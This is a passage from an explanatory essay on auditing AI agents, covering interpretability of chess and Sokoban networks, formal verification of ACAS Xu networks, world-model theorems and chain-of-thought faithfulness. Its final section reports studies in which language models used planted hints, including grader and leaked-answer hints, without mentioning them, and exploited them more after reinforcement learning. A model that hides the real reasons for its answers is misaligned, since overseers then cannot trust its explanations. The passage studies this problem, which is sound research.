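| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and declined on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If the gains are whole numbers of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for these counts and this average. The improvement may well be real, but it is less certain than they report.

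The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They note that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level already do that routinely. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero moves would have helped to distinguish that habit from learning the concepts, but the researchers used such a comparison only for the networks they taught. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that the method finds only concepts that a sparse weighted sum can represent and assumes one concept per plan, and that the study time was fixed.

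One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. White's natural move is bishop to e3, which the grandmaster played. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as after the natural move, except that Black's pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players would normally consider a bad trade. It works here because the advanced pawn has weakened the position of Black's king.

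The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues can explain the moves in each puzzle, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. They loosely describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, which could apply to much of good chess. An auditor could add the concept's weights to her list and check whether another version of AlphaZero has something similar, but without a clearer description, a chess expert couldn't tell her whether the concept is right wherever it applies.

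## Can a network's decision procedure be reverse-engineered?

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a concept, but not how the network computes it or uses it to choose an action. To reverse-engineer a policy, researchers trace those steps, then change some of them and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted. Some of the most thorough work of this kind is on a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

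### Pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. Because one careless push can make a puzzle impossible, good play seems to require planning.

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning, without a description of the rules or a built-in method for looking ahead. The agent typically earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

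The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. As in KataGo's channels, the calculation is the same everywhere on the board. To update a square, the network adds up weighted values from that square and its eight neighbours. The nine weights connecting one channel to another are called a *kernel*. All three layers run three times before each move, and activations carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue a calculation it started on an earlier move.

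Networks of this design solve more levels if experimenters make them stand still for the first few moves. They may be using the time to plan, but this result alone doesn't show that.

### Changing the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They guessed that the network would keep track of the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers ran it for 3,000 episodes and labelled the squares afterwards.

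The linear probes given only the 32 activations at a single square in one layer predicted both targets far better than probes given the board itself. Adding activations from the neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network apparently stores its information about a square at that square.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box over the first few moves, others grew backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, the arrows predicted what it would do with steadily increasing accuracy.

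To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 activations at square $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for answer $k$, such as "a box leaves to the right". The experiment used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. Each intervention added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it normally avoids.

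| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

With random weights, disturbing the network on the short route was sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one, and success rates varied widely from one random list to another. The gap is still large in most cases, and largest for boxes in the third layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plans it contains.

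### Ninety-six channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC with the same design, trained separately. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found they could read most of the plan without probes. A "box right" channel, for instance, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

| Group | What it holds | Channels | Intervention score |
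|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | where boxes will go | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | where the agent will go | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined path | several directions together | 29 | |
| Next action, on the grid | the next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | the next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entities | mostly targets, some boxes and the agent | 8 | |
| No label | unclear | 21 | |

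The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the *path channels*. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the first push is over, and then the later push moves to a short-term channel.

To test the labels, the researchers wiped what some channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute their values from a single view of the board. Wiping the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the share by 41.3 percent. The agent still solved over two-fifths as many levels without any memory in its path channels,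 which may be because it can rebuild enough of a plan within a single move on the easier levels.

The intervention scores come from 10,000 moves. For each one, the researchers edited a group of channels to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. The box-movement channels' score of 86.3 percent is more informative about planning than the pooled channels' 99.7 percent, because the pooled channels feed the final step that picks the action. Agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers think these channels scored low because the test also included moves where it was.

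Probes from earlier work scored 82.5 percent for boxes but only 20.7 percent for the agent in the same test. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a plan well without identifying the activations the network uses to act on it.

### How a path grows

Because the plan can be read directly, the researchers could also interpret the weights between channels. A box that the agent pushes right lands on the next square, where the agent may push it right again. The network has a forward kernel for this step: when "box right" is active on a square, the kernel also activates it on the next square to the right. A backward kernel activates it on the previous square, because a box arriving from the left must have come from there. Other kernels make turns, for example from "box right" to "box down".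 Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight where possible.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and a target is on square 6. In simplified form, kernels that respond to the image activate "box right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target. The network then extends the route from both ends. The first round adds squares 2 and 4, and the next adds square 3, which completes the route.

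Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. If a path has already run into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along it, weakening the last few steps so that another route can take over. When a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. Setting the kernels between two such channels to zero left both routes active.

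The researchers tested the pruning on a 20 by 20 level. A route growing back from the target took the wrong branch at a junction, hit a wall and faded. The network then found the right route. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other functions.

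An auditor could compare much of the network's procedure with what a Sokoban player knows, such as that a push moves a box one square and that boxes don't go through walls. Players also prefer shorter routes, but the network seems to have no measure of a route's length, and it usually picks a short route because the two ends meet sooner. To test this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each of which needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and picked the longer one. Such a start may never occur in ordinary play, so a performance test would probably have missed the difference.

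### Scaling up to a larger board

The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards. It could solve a 20 by 20 version of the level with the junction, but not the 30 by 30 or 40 by 40 versions. It failed on these because activations in the path channels faded as a path got longer, and the plan never extended beyond 10 to 15 squares.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive this is. If each square multiplies the activation by a gain $g$, then after $n$ squares it is

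$$A_n = g^n A_0$$

With a hypothetical gain of 0.8 per square, only 3.5 percent of the activation remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the gain by 1.2 raises it to 0.96, which leaves 54 percent. Multiplying it by 1.4 instead raises it to 1.12, so the activation grows with distance, whether or not the path leads anywhere useful.

After the researchers multiplied some of the network's weights by a constant, without further training, the network solved the 40 by 40 level, which has 16 times as many squares as the boards it trained on. The main text of their paper gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 board, with its activations changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably right.

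This is strong evidence for the account, because the researchers used it to find a fault and a repair that worked. The repair was less precise than the main text implies. The researchers credit the extension kernels there, but in the appendix they say that they scaled all the weights that update and maintain the network's memory, and that scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. They also had to replace the network's final step, which accepts only one board size, with a small model that picks the same action 77.9 percent of the time.

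### Why Sokoban was a good case

A person can look at 96 channels one by one. On a 10 by 10 board they contain 9,600 activations, compared with about 328,000 in the 20 layers of AlphaZero's network. Each channel is laid out like the board, apart from shifts of a square or two, so once the researchers had corrected those shifts, they could compare an activation with what happened at the same square. A kernel applies the same nine weights at every square, so the researchers only had to explain those weights once. Small kernels also suit Sokoban, because a push affects only neighbouring squares.

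The channels might have been harder to read if each had represented several concepts, as in superposition. Researchers had also been studying this design since 2019 and knew from earlier probes what to look for.

Four more networks of the same design, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, although an automatic method of labelling them only partly matched the manual labels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs may learn different procedures. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) found that Sokoban agents with memory did best with four layers, while those without it did best with eight and still scored lower. Agents without memory must plan from scratch at each move, so their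 procedure could well be different.

Some of this work may soon be automated. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether and how it planned. The agents had no web access and were not given the 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of that paper's 11 findings. They were better at building probes than at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they missed the finding that the network searches from both ends.

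The language models behind these teams may have been trained on the published paper. But memory can't fully explain the teams' results, because other research systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. One of the 2025 paper's authors rated 24 of the teams' proposals that went beyond the paper and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for pursuing minor details.

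### Chess and robots

Work on other agents has generally explained less of the procedure. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and others studied agents that learn from images. Bush and colleagues class the paper with work on saliency maps. Studies of maze-solving agents have found representations of the maze, but Taufeeque and colleagues say these studies don't analyse the algorithm that uses the representations.

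Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by self-play, and its network can choose good moves without any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network on puzzles that require seeing a few moves ahead. The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on activations at the square where the player's second move would land. Part of the network carries information from that later move back to the earlier one, and a probe predicted the later move with 92 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though this varied greatly between positions.

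Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that the network often finds a winning move but plays a different one. They applied the network's final step to each earlier layer to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing another. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. By the same criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

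The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. Probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the puzzles it solved. But 87 percent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly chose a quiet move instead. The researchers concluded that its last layers favour safe play and override the solution. When they changed the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

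That result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than remove an override. The network solved 519 new puzzles with the change but failed 129 it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly how the network implements its preference for safety.

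In robotics, some policies are *vision-language-action models*, which start as models of images and text and are then trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for units that push the model's output towards related words, such as words for slowness, and fixed those units at a high activation. With the "low" units active, a real robot arm carried a toy penguin along a lower path than in any other condition. The "slow" units reduced the size of the movements the model output, but in that test the arm carried out the unaltered commands and the researchers only recorded the altered ones.

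Activating the "high" and "fast" units changed little, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast. Activating random units also had little effect, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than activating the units. The experiments show that some familiar concepts affect how these robots move, but they don't show how the model decides where to reach or when to let go. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of units can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can change between models and tasks.

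### How complete is a partial mechanism?

The Sokoban work gives an auditor good answers about presence and use. It also helps with correctness, because it showed that plans fade over long distances and that the preference for short routes depends on which route connects first.

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network. They couldn't label 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total. They describe these as not very useful, and wiping all 37 channels outside the path groups did fairly little damage. Still, a channel that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect the solve rate.

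The labels also describe the channels less precisely than the table suggests. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features, such as where the boxes are and where the agent will push them. The correlation was 0.664 for box-movement channels and 0.480 for combined path channels, so the features account for about 44 percent and 23 percent of the variation, respectively. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't capture plans that are still forming or that the network has rejected. Some of the unexplained variation is probably harmless detail, but the analysis doesn't establish how much.

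The account of path channels and kernels leaves two kinds of behaviour unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what makes it switch. Its choice of plan can also change when the researchers slightly alter an obstacle or move the agent by one square, even when the change doesn't affect which plan is best. An auditor would worry more about the second behaviour, because responding to an irrelevant change may mean the agent is relying on a shortcut.

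If every decision had to pass through a few understood channels, an auditor could check what reaches them and ignore the rest. Editing the four pooled channels nearly always changes the action, but this shows only that they can control the action when someone sets them by hand. To learn what sets them in ordinary play, the auditor would have to trace their inputs back through the other channels, including the 21 without labels.

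## What can be proved about a network without reading it?

The Sokoban network's 21 unlabelled channels would matter less if an auditor could prove that the agent never makes a certain kind of mistake. The proof would cover the whole calculation, including the parts nobody understands.

*Formal verification* is the search for such proofs. The auditor states a rule as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, such as "whenever the input is in this range, the output is at most 1". A program called a solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including infinitely many that nobody could have tested. Thrun's proofs about the robot arm and the proofs about VIPER's small trees worked on the same principle.

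### Splitting a small network into cases

A network from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input, $x$, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The paper says that the output always equals the input, but its equations give the absolute value of the input. Suppose $x$ is a vehicle's distance to the right of the lane's centre in metres, and $y$ is how strongly it steers back. The rule is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when the vehicle is within a metre of the centre. The solver therefore looks for an input $x$ with $-1 \le x \le 1$ that gives $y > 1$.

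A quick method is to work out the range of each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. That is true but too loose to prove the rule, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never both positive. The solver can get a better answer by considering each combination of on and off:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible $x$ | Output | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | no |
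| off | on | −1 to 0 | $-x$ | no |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | no |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | no |

In each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. None of the four cases allows a violation, so the rule holds. If the limit had been 0.5, the first case would have contained a counterexample, such as $x = 0.75$.

A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a solver has to avoid most of the splitting. Ranges often make a split unnecessary. If $x$ were between 0.2 and 1, they would show that unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, also delays splitting. It starts with values that may be inconsistent with the ReLU units, corrects them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. On larger networks, splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle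 the rest.

### Advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about onboard memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

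Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

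An earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters but could miss bad advice in situations between them. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten rules. One states that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right". To check it, the solver searched the specified ranges for values of the five inputs that made some other advice score at least as low as "strong right". After about five hours and 58,914 splits, it proved that none existed.

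| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear" (two rules) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
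| Near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The solver also proved the other three rules, each for a single network, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The 35 counterexamples in the second row were not faults. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise a turn even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers accepted this behaviour, in effect correcting the rule. Like ONCOCIN's checker, a solver can show that two things disagree but not which one is wrong. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault, in which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the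 developers planned to retrain the network.

ACAS Xu is unusually easy to audit because its inputs are quantities that pilots have names for, and the lookup table already specifies what the networks should do. Even so, the proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, and Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

### How far have verifiers come?

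Developers of these solvers have competed every year since 2020. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights and constants each, were still among the tasks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each set of tasks has a total time limit of six hours, whereas Reluplex spent 110 hours on a single ACAS Xu rule. The best solvers run on graphics processors and combine the two methods from the example above, calculating ranges first and splitting where the ranges are too loose. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

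The size of the largest network in the competition, 138 million weights and constants, overstates what verifiers can do, because some of the rules for that network let only a single pixel change. Another set of tasks used vision transformers that its designers had shrunk to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. A third used six image classifiers that researchers had trained with this kind of proof in mind. When the researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 rules about these classifiers, it timed out on 5 percent of the rules overall and 14 percent of those for the hardest classifier.

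Some tasks do concern behaviour over time. One set covers nine control problems in which two to six numbers describe each situation. A network marks some situations as safe, and the solver has to show that they are safe and that the system never leaves them. Each problem includes a description of how the system moves, so a proof is only as reliable as that description. These networks have at most about 4,000 weights and constants.

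A proof also depends on the solver being correct. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its results are not guaranteed, according to Katz and colleagues. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed solver 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed until somebody finds a real counterexample. The organisers want solvers to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

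### Red lights and pixels

The rule "do not enter on red" is easy to state if one of the network's inputs is the colour of the traffic light. The solver looks for a situation in which the light is red, the car is at the stop line and the network's output is to drive on. If the input is a camera image, the rule has to cover every image that shows a red light for the car's own lane, even if the light is tiny, half hidden by a lorry or washed out by the sun. It also has to exclude images in which the only red comes from something else, such as a brake light or a billboard. Nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks out exactly the right images, and such a formula could itself serve as the car's traffic-light detector.

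Some rules are easy to state in terms of pixels. One is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular image never change the network's answer. One of the six classifiers labeled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Such a proof for a photograph of a red light would be useful against tampering, but it wouldn't show how the network would classify the light at the next junction.

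This problem becomes more important as developers replace hand-written driving code with networks. In hand-written code, one component can detect the colour of the light while a separate rule makes the car stop on red. An auditor can read or verify the rule, and then only has to test the component that detects the light. An *end-to-end* network, like ALVINN, maps camera images directly to driving commands, so it has no such rule to read. A probe might find activations that track the colour of the light, but a rule stated in terms of the probe's output would inherit the probe's mistakes.

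One way around the problem is to attach a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's tasks, this network receives an aircraft's position on a taxiway, the error in its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. It generates the image the aircraft's camera would capture and passes it to the network that steers. The solver treats the two as a single network with four inputs, so the auditor can state rules about position and heading. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. A generator trained on ALVINN's training road would probably have put grass in every image, so the proof would not have covered the bridge.

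Traffic regulators mostly learn of such failures after they happen. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into traffic-law violations that covers about 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a system that drives under a person's supervision. According to a Xinhua news agency article reprinted in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

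The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, which could lead to a recall. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (September 2026) reports that incidents continued over the following year, but it is unclear whether the inquiry has formally moved to a further stage. A separate, older investigation covers crashes in glare, fog and dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the regulator has upgraded the older investigation to an engineering analysis, meaning it has found enough evidence to suggest the problem may be real. In October 2026 the regulator was also reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

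The Xinhua report does not explain why the cars ran red lights. If an end-to-end network controlled the cars, investigators would have no rule to look up and would have to rely on tests, crash data and other partial evidence.

### What a capable agent must contain

Another kind of proof derives what an agent must contain from its success. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals contains an accurate *world model*. A world model here is the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, for every combination of the three. An auditor can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices without seeing its weights.

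The theorem makes three main assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can see everything about its situation.
- The agent receives a goal along with the situation, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences.
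- For every goal with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 percent of the time, and an auditor wants to find that figure. She offers the robot a choice between two goals, each involving ten tries at the door. It can beep first and then have the door open at most $k$ times, or flash a light first and then have it open more than $k$ times. The beep or flash serves only to show which goal the robot has chosen, so she never has to watch it try the door.

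| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The auditor raises $k$ one step at a time. A perfect robot flashes its light up to $k = 6$ and beeps from $k = 7$. She subtracts a half from the value of $k$ at which the robot switches and divides by the number of tries, which gives $6.5/10 = 0.65$. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse goal if that goal is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

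In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten tries require 21 subgoals, one for the first action and two for each try. With a failure rate of 0.5, the error for the door is at most about 0.20. Reducing that limit to 0.02 would take 1,050 tries, or 2,101 subgoals. Few real agents could be trusted to achieve a goal that long, even at half the best possible success rate.

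The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, a goal with 1,000 tries and a failure rate of 0.5 still gives an error limit of 0.0014. That is larger than the event's probability of 0.001, so the agent may know nothing about the event and still satisfy the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only immediate results. Such an agent just has to know which action is most likely to work, and its choices may be the same whether that action works 90 or 10 percent of the time. The theorem also does not cover an agent trained for a single task, such as balancing a pole, because nobody can give it other goals.

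The researchers tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption, so the procedure seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

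The experiment is less persuasive because the agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. It shows only that the procedure can recover, without access to the model, what was already known to be there. A test on an agent with no built-in model would have been more informative. The size of the errors is also hard to judge. The paper says they are averages over all combinations of situation, action and outcome. With 20 possible outcomes, guessing zero for every probability would give an average error of 0.05, lower than many of the trained agents' errors. If the average instead covers only outcomes that can occur, the same guess would give an error of at least 0.2, and the results look much better.

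Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply when part of the environment is hidden, as it is for any car on a real road. They also say it does not show that the agent uses its world model, for planning or anything else. The procedure recovers the true probabilities to within the error limit, which makes it an odd way to look for an agent's mistakes, since a better guarantee leaves less room for the agent to be wrong. They describe a variant that recovers what the agent takes the probabilities to be, but it assumes that the agent has a world model and mostly acts in line with it.

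The auditor must also describe situations and goals in a form the agent accepts, which is again difficult when the agent's input is pixels. And a world model contains only predictions. A driving agent's model might correctly estimate the chance of a collision after entering a junction on red, but the auditor would still have to check whether the agent stops at a red light.

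## Do agents that reason in words close the gap?

Many recent agents can answer an auditor's questions in English. They run on *language models*, neural networks that produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text becomes actions, such as moving a piece or running a command. Developers train many of these models, partly by reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer or act. The models also accept written instructions, so an operator can give a model a rule in the words an expert would use.

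This seems to solve the vocabulary problem, the largest difference between weights and rules. But a program carries out ONCOCIN's Rule 75 exactly as written, whereas a language model's weights combine an instruction with everything else in the input, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. An auditor has to separate three things:

- A rule the agent can *recite*. Asked what to do at a red light, it answers that it should stop.
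- A rule the agent *cites*. Its chain of thought at a particular junction mentions that the light is red.
- A rule that *determines* the action. The agent stops because the light is red, and would have driven on if it had been green.

The learner driver could recite the rule about mirrors, but the rule did not determine how she changed lanes. ALVINN steered by the grass beside the road and could not state a rule or cite one as a reason for its steering.

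### Hints that models use but don't mention

To check whether a model cites the reasons that determine its answer, researchers need to know the real reason, so they plant one. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it did in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning made models exploit such hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

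Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influencing a model if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

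| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

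With Claude as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference could be because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement.

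The row about the professor shows why that last point matters. In its chain of thought, the model might mention the professor's opinion, work through the question and arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge who asks whether the argument relies on the professor's opinion may decide that it doesn't. The model has cited the rule in some sense, but a reader would still misunderstand why it chose that answer.

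An auditor who sees only the final answers will miss most mentions of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the admission, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might report its ordinary reasons more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests this without hints by looking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely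 faithful.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may still be highly informative for spotting bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation inside the model.

### Working out the right move and making another

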